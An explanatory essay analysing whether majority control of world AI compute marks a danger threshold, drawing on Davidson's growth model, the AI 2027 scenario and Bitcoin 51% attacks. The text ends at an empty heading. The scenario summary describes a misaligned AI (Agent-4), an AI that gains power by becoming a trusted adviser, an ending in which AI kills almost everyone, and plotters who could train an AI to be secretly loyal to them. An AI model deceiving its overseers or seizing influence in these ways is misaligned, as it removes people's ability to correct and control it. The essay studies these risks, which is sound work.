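# Majority control of world AI compute as a danger threshold

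## What a majority of world AI compute means and why it is proposed as a danger line

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips built for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, and inference is running the model afterwards. A compute share is one actor's AI compute divided by the world total, where an actor is a company, a state or any other body that can direct its chips under a single decision. Some writers on AI and political power propose a majority threshold, meaning that they consider an actor's control dangerous once its compute share exceeds half. Most of the reasoning behind this proposal comes from an argument about national economies, and few people have spelled out what it assumes.

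### How analysts count compute

The OECD describes several kinds of AI chip. The most widely used are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and so suit the arithmetic of training. Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) perform a single function. Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count would mislead, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same capacity. A chip three times as powerful as an H100 counts as 3 H100e.

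No public register of these chips exists. The research group Epoch AI estimates total sales from company earnings commentary, industry analysts and press reports, then assigns the chips to owners using an informal definition of ownership rather than a strict legal one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. That is close to the installed stock, meaning all AI chips in existence, weighted by capacity. Only about 16 million H100e were operational, assuming that a chip takes a quarter of a year to go from sale to service. The choice of total can determine whether an actor has crossed the line, since one running 8 million H100e would have held about half of operational compute but only about 40% of everything sold. A share could also be measured against new production, the capacity added in a given period,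 and a company can take most of this year's chips while holding a small part of the stock.

The numerator is also ambiguous, because the company that owns the chips is often not the one that uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the example of Anthropic, which rents some of its capacity from Google. Both are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable models. Google is also a hyperscaler, one of the five largest data center companies along with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Together the five owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. But the threshold concerns a single actor, and none of the five has a majority alone.

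### Why compute stands in for power

Compute limits how many AI systems an actor can train and run, and how good they are. According to Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, compute for both training and inference drives improvements in what AI can do. A developer with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) at the same time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Compute also helps produce the next generation of AI. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project projects that the leading company will spend 35% of its compute on research experiments and another 20% on generating training data.

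The political worry is that AI systems could replace the people rulers depend on. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI workers could remove that check, and estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. In *Dylan Patel*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, used a far lower rate of about a million white-collar workers per gigawatt of data center power. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but in both, the number of AI workers grows with the number of chips.

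Outsiders can also count compute. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares it to oil and steel capacity because it is scarce, controllable, concentrated, and useful to both economies and armies. The institute concedes that others rank compute no higher than talent or data, or think it futile to control because software keeps getting more efficient. But chips, unlike ideas, can be located and monitored, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, discusses ways to do this for existing AI chips. Compute appeals as a proxy for power partly because it is convenient to track, which is not evidence that compute is what power depends on.

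### The argument for one half

An actor with more than half of the world's AI compute has more than all other holders combined, so no alliance among them can outweigh it. With half or less, the others can match or outweigh it by combining. If three holders have 40%, 30% and 30%, for example, the largest has more than either rival but less than the two together. Bitcoin's users watch for a majority of the network's hashrate (the guesses per second that miners make to add blocks) for the same reason.

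Tom Davidson gives the most careful version of this reasoning in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The essay, which he calls speculative, is about gross domestic product (GDP). He supposes that advanced AI lets economies turn output into more labor, which produces more output, so growth speeds up. His model is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. Differentiating gives dY/dt = kY², so the growth rate is kY, proportional to output. Larger economies therefore grow faster, and the gap between them and smaller ones widens without limit.

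In this model, countries that trade with each other grow like one large economy, so a bloc of smaller countries can overtake even the largest one. If the United States begins with 25% of world output and tries to grow alone, everyone else can form a bloc with 75% and outgrow it. A country has to start with more than 50% for its lead to grow whatever bloc the others form, because below that share the others can combine to reverse its lead.

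Carrying the argument over to compute takes three assumptions:

- Compute adds up across holders, so a coalition's chips are worth as much as the same number under one owner.
- The majority holder acts as one.
- Compute decides the contest.

Adding up compute may overstate or understate an actor's strength relative to its rivals. Rival companies have separate data centers, trade secrets and customers, and may be unable to pool them. If a coalition lost a third of its capacity as a result, an actor with just over 40% of the compute would outweigh the remaining 60%. Software also matters, because effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. An actor with 40% of the chips needs software only 1.5 times as efficient as everyone else's to match them. The AI Corner, a newsletter, reports in its summary of the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that the compute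 needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that pace, a factor of 1.5 is only four or five months' progress.

Davidson uses an imaginary world of 100 people with equal shares of GDP to show why a majority might fail to act as one. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might never join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a government can stop its own territory from splintering, though he doubts that the United States as it now works would stop its companies from selling other countries the technologies that let them catch up. He expects a company to be better coordinated than a country, which makes the compute version of the argument stronger on this point than the original.

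The assumption that compute decides the contest looks weakest to me-too rivals and to generals alike, since copying and force both get around it.

Davidson is least sure about copying. Countries behind the frontier can adopt technologies that the leader had to discover, so a majority of GDP is enough only if the leader works hard to stop them from spreading. He also considers a company that buys the vast majority of AI compute and ends up with nearly all of the world's cognitive labor, adjusted for quality. The company would still own few factories or machines. It would have to build up enough physical capital to rival the roughly $400 trillion held by everyone else before a competitor caught up, which Davidson thinks is unlikely.

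Nuclear weapons are a separate obstacle. In an exchange posted under the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the US economy is 15 times Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but answered that a large enough technological lead would probably defeat nuclear deterrence eventually. Seizing a single state, by contrast, can take very little force. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. Both groups were far short of a majority of their country's forces, and succeeded because others did not intervene.

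### Who has proposed it, and in what words

The general worry about concentrated control of AI is much more common than the specific threshold of 50% of compute. Davidson's "more than 50%" refers to GDP. *AI-Enabled Coups* focuses on exclusive access to frontier AI, and says the risk is much higher if a single project develops it but remains serious with several. Another Forethought piece, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, counts how many projects have enough compute and software to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems. Enough compute is an absolute amount, so as the world total grows, ten actors with a tenth each could all have it.

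An article from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, comes closer. In its invented scenario, two AI companies merge into one that controls 60% of the compute used to train and run American AI systems, and a president tries and fails to block the merger. The 60% covers only one country's compute, and the article does not present it as a limit. The article also warns of economic forces that could give one country or company more political power than everyone else combined. The majority threshold is based on the same comparison, but the warning does not mention chips.

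For comparison, no country today earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%, according to the same article. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in $680 billion against a world GDP of $110 trillion, or about 0.6%. Even this overstates its share, because revenue includes what a shop pays its suppliers, while GDP excludes such double counting. A majority of compute is a share of one industry's equipment rather than of world output, but a rough calculation can relate the two. 80,000 Hours notes that about half of world GDP pays for human labor and that a similar fraction may one day pay for AI labor. If that money were divided in proportion to compute, an actor with half the compute would collect about a quarter of world output. That would be unprecedented for a company, but it would only match the largest country today and fall well short of the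 majority of GDP that Davidson's argument requires.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, one company's share of compute rises from 20% to 50%. The group's *AI 2040*, whose main scenario is called Plan A, describes itself as a recommendation, not a prediction. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, describes the plan's detailed provisions for making all use of compute visible to governments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A also flags a risk at a much lower percentage, that one actor could quietly gather computing power equal to 5–10% of all the consumer hardware of 2026. Although this looks like a share, it is an absolute amount because the reference year is fixed.

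The most explicit references to a majority come from commentary. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if current trends continued, OpenAI and Anthropic would be "controlling most of the usable flops in the world" by the end of 2028 (flops are the arithmetic operations that chips perform). The episode's page also quotes him as saying that "every force is screeching towards centralization." His forecast was about two companies that rent much of their compute. The danger, according to The AI Corner's summary, is that if those companies' systems turned out to be misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their makers did not intend, most of the world's effective labor would be misaligned too. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) treats concentrated compute as a threat without naming a threshold, and puts the United States' share of high-performance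 AI compute at about 75%.

Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024) had 58 forecasters, who put the chance at 3%, within a range of 1% to 14%. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The forecasters estimated the chance of economic dominance, which is little guide to how likely majority control of compute is, or how dangerous it would be.

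No law or treaty in force appears to use a majority of world AI compute as a limit. Rules based on compute usually set an absolute amount for training a single model, such as 10²⁶ operations. More models exceed a fixed limit like this as training compute grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above that level by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. By contrast, only one actor at a time can exceed a majority threshold, however much total compute grows. Competition authorities could in principle act on concentration well before any actor held a majority, but the OECD found that their enforcement in AI compute had been limited so far, despite few suppliers and considerable cross-ownership.

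### Development, services and control

A share of compute also does not show what has become concentrated. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* separates three things that people often conflate. AI development is concentrated when a few organizations build most of the leading models. AI services are concentrated when a few companies host the models and sell access to them. Development can be concentrated without services being concentrated, because a developer can license its models to many hosts. Control is concentrated when a few people decide what the systems do, and it can range from a single president commanding every major AI system to billions of users each giving their own instructions. Barnett judged that development was becoming concentrated and services were consolidating, while control remained fairly diffuse.

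On this view, a company could own 51% of the world's AI chips but control rather little if it rented them all to thousands of customers. Barnett also applies the point to misaligned AI. Barnett argues that the world's AI systems could act together as a single agent, as some fear, only if control were concentrated, and that a handful of dominant developers would not be enough.

One commenter objected that the three form a chain of dependence. Whoever has the hardware and the models can cut everyone else off, and would probably do so just when AI began to advance very fast. Barnett replied with the example of Amazon, which has the final say over its servers but depends on the revenue from renting them, and so leaves its tenants largely free. Contracts and law could protect users further, as they protect a bank's depositors. This seems right for ordinary business but is less reassuring in the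 situation the majority threshold is about, because an owner depends less on its customers once it gains more from using the chips itself than from renting them out. The Dwarkesh Podcast interview describes the leading labs as already moving compute from serving customers to research. Barnett accepts that outsiders can misjudge who is really in control, and gives the example of a government, which could at any time pass a law to nationalize AI and take control from the companies.

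## The AI 2027 scenario: one company's share raised from 20% to 50%

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that comes to control half of the world's AI compute in one of the story's two endings. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and admit that much of it is guesswork. OpenBrain, which has a fictional Chinese rival called DeepCent, uses each generation of its AI to speed up work on the next. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and turns out to be misaligned. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending they do, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain gets its 50% share, they shut Agent-4 down and rebuild on a safer design, and humans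 stay in charge.

### Who has the compute in August 2027

The shares below come from the scenario, except those for other US holders and the rest of the world, which are calculated by subtraction.

| Holder | August 2027 | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 50% |
| All other US holders | 50% | 20% |
| China | 10% | 10% |
| Rest of the world | 20% | 20% |

OpenBrain's share includes all the chips it uses, most of which it doesn't own. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the share of the world's AI compute that the leading company uses will rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, when it will own only about 6%. It also projects that the world's stock will grow tenfold between March 2025 and the end of 2027, to 100 million H100e. A footnote in the scenario gives OpenBrain's project 100 million H100e in September 2027, more than the roughly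 80 million projected for the whole world that autumn. This is presumably a slip, since a fifth of 80 million is 16 million.

The other American holders together have two and a half times as much compute as OpenBrain. That is enough for the coalition that is supposed to restrain any actor below 50%, but they never combine it. Rival companies lobby in July 2027 for rules to slow OpenBrain down, and fail because it already has the president's support. By October the White House worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, although its share is still only about a fifth.

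### From contingency plan to transfer

Officials first discuss nationalizing OpenBrain in February 2027, shortly before China steals one of its models, but the president's advisers talk him out of it. In August the White House draws up a plan to take the data centers of trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain if the American lead comes under threat. It would do this under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The Pentagon also prepares to attack Chinese data centers as a last resort.

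In the race ending, the government never carries out the plan, but OpenBrain stays ahead anyway. Its next model, Agent-5, gains power by becoming an adviser that officials trust and depend on. AI 2027 gives no compute share for OpenBrain after 2027 in this ending, but the AI's rise does not depend on OpenBrain having a majority of compute.

In the slowdown ending, the transfer happens by agreement in November 2027. OpenBrain has spent October training a less capable model, and DeepCent is catching up. The president negotiates with the other American companies, whose leaders accept soft nationalization in return for a place in the merged project. He then uses the Act to close the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and to sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

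The 50% figure comes from logistics. American holders have 70% of the world's AI compute, but Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that OpenBrain could easily absorb only enough of it to reach 50%. The other 20% is in small clusters, runs critical services or would be too hard to secure. Nobody in the scenario aims for half or treats it as a threshold. OpenBrain doesn't have a majority at 50%, because everyone else combined has as much compute as it does, but this hardly matters in practice because the only hostile holder has 10%.

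Even reaching 50% would require a large merger. The *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company's named American rivals will account for 45% of world AI compute use at the end of 2027: 16% for Google's AGI work, 12% for xAI, 11% for Anthropic and 6% for Meta. Adding all of the two largest shares to the leader's 20% would bring it to 48%.

### What the extra 30 points are for

OpenBrain already leads with 20% of world compute, so in August the extra compute would be insurance against losing that lead. By November its purpose is to make up time lost to safety work, because the first safer model speeds up research only by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

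How much time it could win back depends on how closely research speed follows compute. In August DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace, which Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute mainly to its shortage of chips. China has half as much compute as OpenBrain, and according to a footnote DeepCent uses only about 75% of that, or 7.5% of the world's. OpenBrain therefore has about 2.7 times DeepCent's compute. It also has a better model, Agent-3, while DeepCent is working with the stolen Agent-2. Since OpenBrain is still only twice as fast, speed seems to rise less than proportionally with compute.

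The scenario expresses AI's contribution to research as a multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. In August the multipliers are 10 for China and 25 for the United States, which would put DeepCent at 40% of OpenBrain's pace, so "half the pace" is evidently a round number. The ratio is probably lower than 40%, because the multiplier compares a project only with itself and leaves out the advantage of starting with more chips.

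Compute matters this much in the scenario because AI researchers are plentiful, but the chips they need for experiments are scarce. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed, yet algorithms improve only about 50 times faster because the copies have to wait for chips to test their ideas. In the *Compute Forecast*, the leading company uses just 6% of its compute to run its AI researchers, so most of any extra capacity would presumably go to experiments.

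The effect of the transfer is visible only in the slowdown ending, and the gain is modest. In December 2027 OpenBrain and DeepCent have AI of similar ability, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute. By February 2028 OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. Some of that lead comes from American cyberattacks, which by then are slowing China's progress by 40%. The multiplier may again understate the real gap, but OpenBrain's lead in research speed is still far smaller than its lead in compute.

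OpenBrain is also no more patient with the larger share. In April 2028 some researchers ask for more time to check whether the company's first superintelligent model is safe, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind.

The transfer also closes five competing projects, which the percentages don't show, and much of OpenBrain's new power comes from having no American rival left at the frontier. If the government had only switched off the rivals' chips, OpenBrain would have had 20 of the remaining 70 points, or 29%, and would still have been the only American project at the frontier.

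In AI 2027, several people in the new leadership fantasize about taking over the world after the merger. They could train the AI to be secretly loyal to them, or put themselves at the top of its chain of command. Neither method needs a particular share of compute, though both work better when no outside project can detect or oppose them. The plotters hold back partly because they distrust one another. Every committee member can also read the logs of what the others ask the AI, and the whole committee must approve changes to the AI's instructions. An appendix leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power or keeps it for good.

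The nearest thing to a threshold in the scenario comes later and has little to do with ownership. In July 2028 the American and Chinese AIs agree to design a joint successor, and both countries begin replacing their chips with hardware that can run only that successor. Once a supermajority of the chips on each side has been replaced, a government would have to win a civil war against its own machines before it could break the treaty.

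### Could the Defense Production Act move data centers?

Congress passed the Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It allows the president to make companies accept defense contracts and fill them before other orders, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that these powers might be enough to centralize AI development. If the government's project took all the necessary computing resources, no one else could train a frontier model. The effect would resemble nationalization, even though the government would not have taken over any company.

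Presidents have used the Act more narrowly in the past, mostly to give military orders priority. In 2020 Donald Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators, and in 2023 Joe Biden relied on it to make AI developers report their largest training runs. Neither case involved taking a working plant from one company and giving it to a competitor. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which Congress had not authorized. Seizing data centers outright would face the same objection, and the Constitution would require the government to pay a fair price for them.

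Directing who may use them looks more feasible. Developers already rent much of their compute, so the government might order a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft to serve OpenBrain ahead of its other customers. OpenBrain could then reach a 50% share, measured by use, without buying any chips. This would be harder to do to a company that trains its models in its own data centers, as Google and xAI do. Courts would have to decide whether a power to allocate facilities includes letting a rival use them.

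The scenario mostly avoids these questions. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede in a footnote to the August plan that resistance from the companies' chief executives would make it "a huge political and legal nightmare", and suggest buying them off. In November the companies don't sue, and they accept token payments for their chips. The Act here formalizes a deal that everyone has already made. This is much more plausible than a forced transfer, but reaching 50% then depends on the consent of the companies that lose by it. *Soft Nationalization* gives another reason to doubt a sudden takeover. It expects the government to extend its control step by step rather than launch a new Manhattan Project, because the industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants.

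### One Western project or several

In an essay on centralizing Western AGI development, Davidson and Hadshar examine whether such a merger would be wise. One argument for merging is that pooling compute should speed up the combined project and lengthen its lead over China. A longer lead could make the race less intense, because the project would have room to slow down later, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is most valuable. The project would also have fewer domestic competitors, which would reduce the pressure to cut corners, and probably more money and government help to protect its models from theft.

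Several things could cancel the gain. A single project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might centralize in response, try harder to steal the models, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause.

*AI 2027* removes one of these objections by having China centralize first. From mid-2026 the Chinese government steers new chips and researchers to DeepCent, so by late 2027 it has little left to pool in response. But the worry about pausing comes true in the slowdown ending.

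Davidson and Hadshar weigh the speed against the loss of checks on power. Rival projects employ people who have the skill to notice wrongdoing, including hidden loyalties in a model, and a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems, which spreads the benefits and leaves outsiders less helpless. A lone project would not face that pressure. It would also be closer to the government, if only because the president would not have to divide limited attention among several projects.

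Careful design could restore some of this. The project could let many firms adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could restrict its lobbying or its right to make money. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would last, because a project with enormous power could ignore them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which also stresses the need for speed, calls for something like the nuclear chain of command to prevent any one person or group from using the technology unchecked, though this would be hard to build.

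Their best guess, held tentatively, is that centralization is "probably net bad". They write that they could be wrong if no more than one project could be made secure, or if China lacked the compute to respond. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher has more reason to accept a merger that allows more time for safety work.

These arguments depend mostly on the number of independent projects, which a compute share measures only indirectly. None of them requires the share to reach 50%. A merged project with 40% of the world's compute would remove the same competitors and raise the same fears.

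### How the figures have held up

The early compute forecasts look accurate so far. The *Compute Forecast* expected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, with the leading company holding about 9% around that time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had roughly 1.7 million H100e, about a tenth of what was then operational. The scenario's 70% share for the United States is also close to the 75% that Fortune reported. But the leader's share is projected to rise from 9% to 20% mostly during 2026 and 2027, so that increase is still largely a forecast.

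Other parts of the scenario are behind schedule. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, although compute had mostly kept up. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%.

Two of their corrections matter for the consolidation plan. The scenario puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo now estimate the real gap between the top companies at zero to two months. With the companies that close, the government would have no obvious choice of which one to give the chips to, and the others would have less reason to give in. Second, Lifland and colleagues still consider the scenario's mid-2026 figure of 12% a reasonable estimate of China's compute share,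 but they see no sign that China has merged its AI projects. An American merger could therefore provoke the Chinese response that Davidson and Hadshar fear, which has already happened in the scenario.

Kokotajlo and colleagues never recommended the transfer. They present both endings as forecasts and say that they disagree with many of the choices in each. In their later proposal, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A comment under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, apparently by one of the plan's authors, says that the plan is meant to reduce the concentration of power by putting more companies in more countries at the frontier. It relies on each side seeing what the other's chips are doing, rather than on a larger American share. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5%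 of China's chips were in sites open to American auditors, and that China would have similar access to America's chips.

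## Majority hashrate in Bitcoin and other proof-of-work blockchains

In *AI 2027*, nothing in particular changes when OpenBrain's share reaches 50%. But in Bitcoin, a digital currency with no bank behind it, anyone who controls more than half of the computing power that maintains its records can rewrite recent payments. Several people and groups have reached such a majority on Bitcoin and similar currencies, or claimed to, so there is evidence of what they did with it.

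### How proof of work puts payments in order

A bitcoin passes from owner to owner by digital signature. The signature proves who is paying, but not that the payer hasn't already signed the same coin over to someone else. Banks prevent this double-spending by keeping the only ledger. Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the currency under a pseudonym, replaced the bank with a public ledger, the blockchain, that many computers maintain together. They have to agree on which payment came first, and proof of work is how they do it:

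1. The payer broadcasts the payment to the network's computers, called nodes.
2. Some nodes, called miners, collect new payments into a block. Each block also contains a hash of the previous block, which is a short number calculated from the block's contents.
3. The miner adds an arbitrary number to the block and calculates the block's own hash. If the hash doesn't begin with enough zeros, the miner changes the number and tries again. Nobody knows a better method than guessing.
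4. A miner who finds a suitable hash broadcasts the block. Other nodes can check the hash with a single calculation, and they also check that the block's payments are valid.
5. If everything is in order, they start work on the next block, and the finder earns new coins and fees.

Bitcoin adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that miners add a block about every ten minutes. Changing an old payment would change its block's hash, which would break the link to every later block. A forger would have to redo the work for that block and every later one.

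Sometimes two miners find a block at nearly the same time, and the chain splits into two branches. Each node works on the branch it received first, then switches if the other accumulates more total work, which usually means it is longer. Nakamoto preferred work to a vote by internet address because one person could acquire many addresses, whereas guessing requires hardware and electricity. Miners have a financial reason to follow the rule, since the reward for a block is worthless if everyone else abandons its branch.

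### Why half is the dividing line

An attacker can cheat a merchant by paying for goods while secretly mining another branch in which the same coins go back to the attacker. If the secret branch becomes longer than the public one, the attacker publishes it, all the nodes switch to it, and the payment disappears.

Let q be the attacker's share of the hashrate and p = 1 − q the share of everyone else. If q is below one half, the attacker falls further behind on average, and the probability of ever catching up from z blocks behind is (q/p)^z. If q is one half or more, an attacker who keeps mining is certain to catch up eventually, and above one half the gap shrinks on average.

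For an attacker with 10% of the hashrate, q/p is 1/9, so the chance of catching up from five blocks behind is (1/9)^5, or about 1 in 59,000. The merchant's real risk is higher because the attacker has also been mining while the merchant waited for those five blocks. Nakamoto accounts for this by averaging over the number of blocks the attacker might have found by then, using a Poisson distribution with a mean of zq/p. This gives a risk of 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100.

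The paper also calculates how many blocks a merchant should wait to keep the risk below 0.1%. The waiting times below assume one block every ten minutes.

| Attacker's share | Blocks to wait | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 11 | 2 hours |
| 30% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 40% | 89 | 15 hours |
| 45% | 340 | 2.4 days |
| 50% or more | No number is enough | – |

The danger therefore grows well before an attacker has half the hashrate, and at half, waiting for more confirmations stops helping. An attacker with a narrow majority still catches up slowly. With 51%, the attacker gains on average one block for every 50 mined in total, so making up six blocks would take about 300 blocks, or two days. With 60%, making up six blocks would take about five hours.

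A majority miner can reverse its own payments and keep other people's payments out of the chain. It can also ignore every block that others find, and so collect all the rewards. But it can't spend other people's coins, because it can't produce the owners' signatures. Nor can it create money outside the rules, because nodes reject invalid blocks however much work went into them. Nakamoto expected a miner this powerful to earn more by mining honestly than by ruining a currency in which it held its own wealth.

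### How a minority can do harm

*Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) showed that a mining pool with a large minority of the hashrate can take more than its fair share of the rewards. Pools are groups of miners who work together and split the rewards to get a steadier income. In the paper's strategy, called selfish mining, a pool that finds a block keeps it secret and mines on top of it. If the pool finds a second block before anyone else finds one, it leads by two, and the other miners waste their effort on a branch that will lose. When they come within one block, the pool publishes its longer branch and everyone switches to it.

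The pool is at risk when it has only one secret block and someone else finds a competing one. The pool then publishes its block immediately, and the network has two branches of equal length. Eyal and Sirer use γ for the fraction of the other miners who build on the pool's block in this tie. This fraction depends mainly on how quickly the pool can spread its block.

Selfish mining pays if the pool's share of the hashrate is greater than (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ), where γ is the share of the other miners who build on the pool's block. The threshold is one third if none of them do, one quarter if half do, and zero if all do. By Eyal and Sirer's revenue formula, a pool with 40% of the hashrate would earn about 48% of the rewards even at γ = 0, because it wastes a smaller proportion of its work than the other miners do. The pool profits only after the network has lowered the difficulty to make up for the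 discarded blocks, and Bitcoin adjusts its difficulty only about every two weeks.

Eyal and Sirer thought a pool could push γ close to one by setting up many nodes to relay its blocks first. They proposed that miners choose at random between tied branches, which would hold γ at one half. Without a fix, they expected miners to join the selfish pool for its higher pay until it had a majority. No selfish pool has since taken over Bitcoin this way. By the same reasoning, though, a threshold of a third or a quarter could matter more than one half if passing it gives an actor the means to keep growing.

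An attacker may also be able to profit from wrecking the currency. The DSHR's Blog post *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (2025), which defends Bitcoin against this charge, describes a 2024 paper by Soroush Farokhnia and Amir Kafshdar Goharshady. They estimate that a majority of the hashrate would cost about $6.77 billion, but argue that reversing blocks doesn't necessarily require one and that options and futures give people a reason to attack. A trader who has bet on a fall in the price doesn't share the concern for Bitcoin's value that Nakamoto relied on.

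Some proposed defenses therefore start before a miner reaches half of the hashrate. *Mitigating 51% Attacks in Blockchain Systems Through Early Detection and Checkpoint-Based Defense* (2026) uses 45% as an early warning and 50% as the critical level, so that a network can respond while a miner's share is still rising. By Nakamoto's figures, even 45% is late, because a careful merchant would already have to wait more than two days before treating a payment as final.

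### GHash.io and Bitcoin, 2014

In mid-June 2014 GHash.io, a pool run by the exchange CEX.IO, passed half of Bitcoin's hashrate after coming close several times. SiliconANGLE's *GHash gains 51 percent of Bitcoin's mining power, should you worry?* (2014) listed fears including delayed payments and double-spending, none of which seem to have come true. Pick's *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit* (2014) reports that the price of Bitcoin fell by as much as 11% in 12 hours and then recovered, and that observers saw no suspicious activity on the network.

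The company said that it would never attack Bitcoin, and one of its executives, Jeffrey Smith, argued that it had invested too much to gain from an attack. At an industry meeting in July, it agreed to do all it could to stay below 39.99% of the hashrate. CoinDesk's *GHash Commits to 40% Hashrate Cap at Bitcoin Mining Summit* reported that this included asking miners to move to other pools. SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014) pointed out that the pool had already promised to stay under 40% and had broken that promise in June.

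Friedenbach (2014) objected to the 39.99% cap on a Bitcoin mailing list. He applied Nakamoto's calculation to a pool with 40% of the hashrate and found that it would have a 50% chance of reversing a payment six blocks deep, a common standard for treating a payment as final. A pool that keeps to the cap could therefore still reverse payments to merchants if it turned dishonest, even without a majority. GHash.io's behavior supports Nakamoto's view that a miner with a large stake in the currency will usually protect it, though one pool's restraint over a short period is weak evidence.

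### Ethereum Classic, 2019 and 2020

Attackers did use majority hashrate against Ethereum Classic, a much smaller currency. In January 2019 they double-spent 219,500 coins worth $1.1 million, according to Perkins Coie's *Blockchain Attacks and the Fight for Immutability* (2019). Three more attacks followed in the summer of 2020.

The first attack began on July 31. Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack* traced $5.6 million in double-spent coins to a miner who had rented hashrate for about $192,000, roughly one twenty-ninth of that amount. On August 6 the same miner replaced another 4,236 blocks, which took 15 hours of mining. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August* found that about half of the attempted double-spending succeeded, yielding $1.68 million. The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020) reported that the last attack, at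 the end of August, replaced more than 7,000 blocks, or about two days of mining.

The attacker did not need to own a majority of the mining hardware. Bitquery (2020) concluded that the same attack could happen to any proof-of-work currency whose hashrate is cheap to rent. Ethereum Classic was especially exposed because the far larger Ethereum network used a very similar kind of mining, so there was plenty of suitable hardware outside Ethereum Classic. Its own hashrate was also shrinking, which made a majority cheaper to obtain. CoinDesk reported a drop of nearly 20% within days in early August.

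Budish (2024) argues in *Trust at Scale* that any proof-of-work currency is safe only if its users continuously pay miners enough to make an attack cost more than it would bring in. Unless the law also deters attackers, this security gets very expensive as the amounts at stake grow. In Budish's analysis, an attacker with half of the hashrate can attack successfully, but will profit only if the proceeds exceed the cost.

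Shares of Ethereum Classic's hashrate also changed so suddenly because the total left out hardware that could have mined it but was doing something else. The world total of AI compute includes chips regardless of what they are being used for. But an owner's share of one part of that total, such as the compute used for training, could jump in the same way if the owner switched chips from other work.

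### Qubic and Monero, 2025

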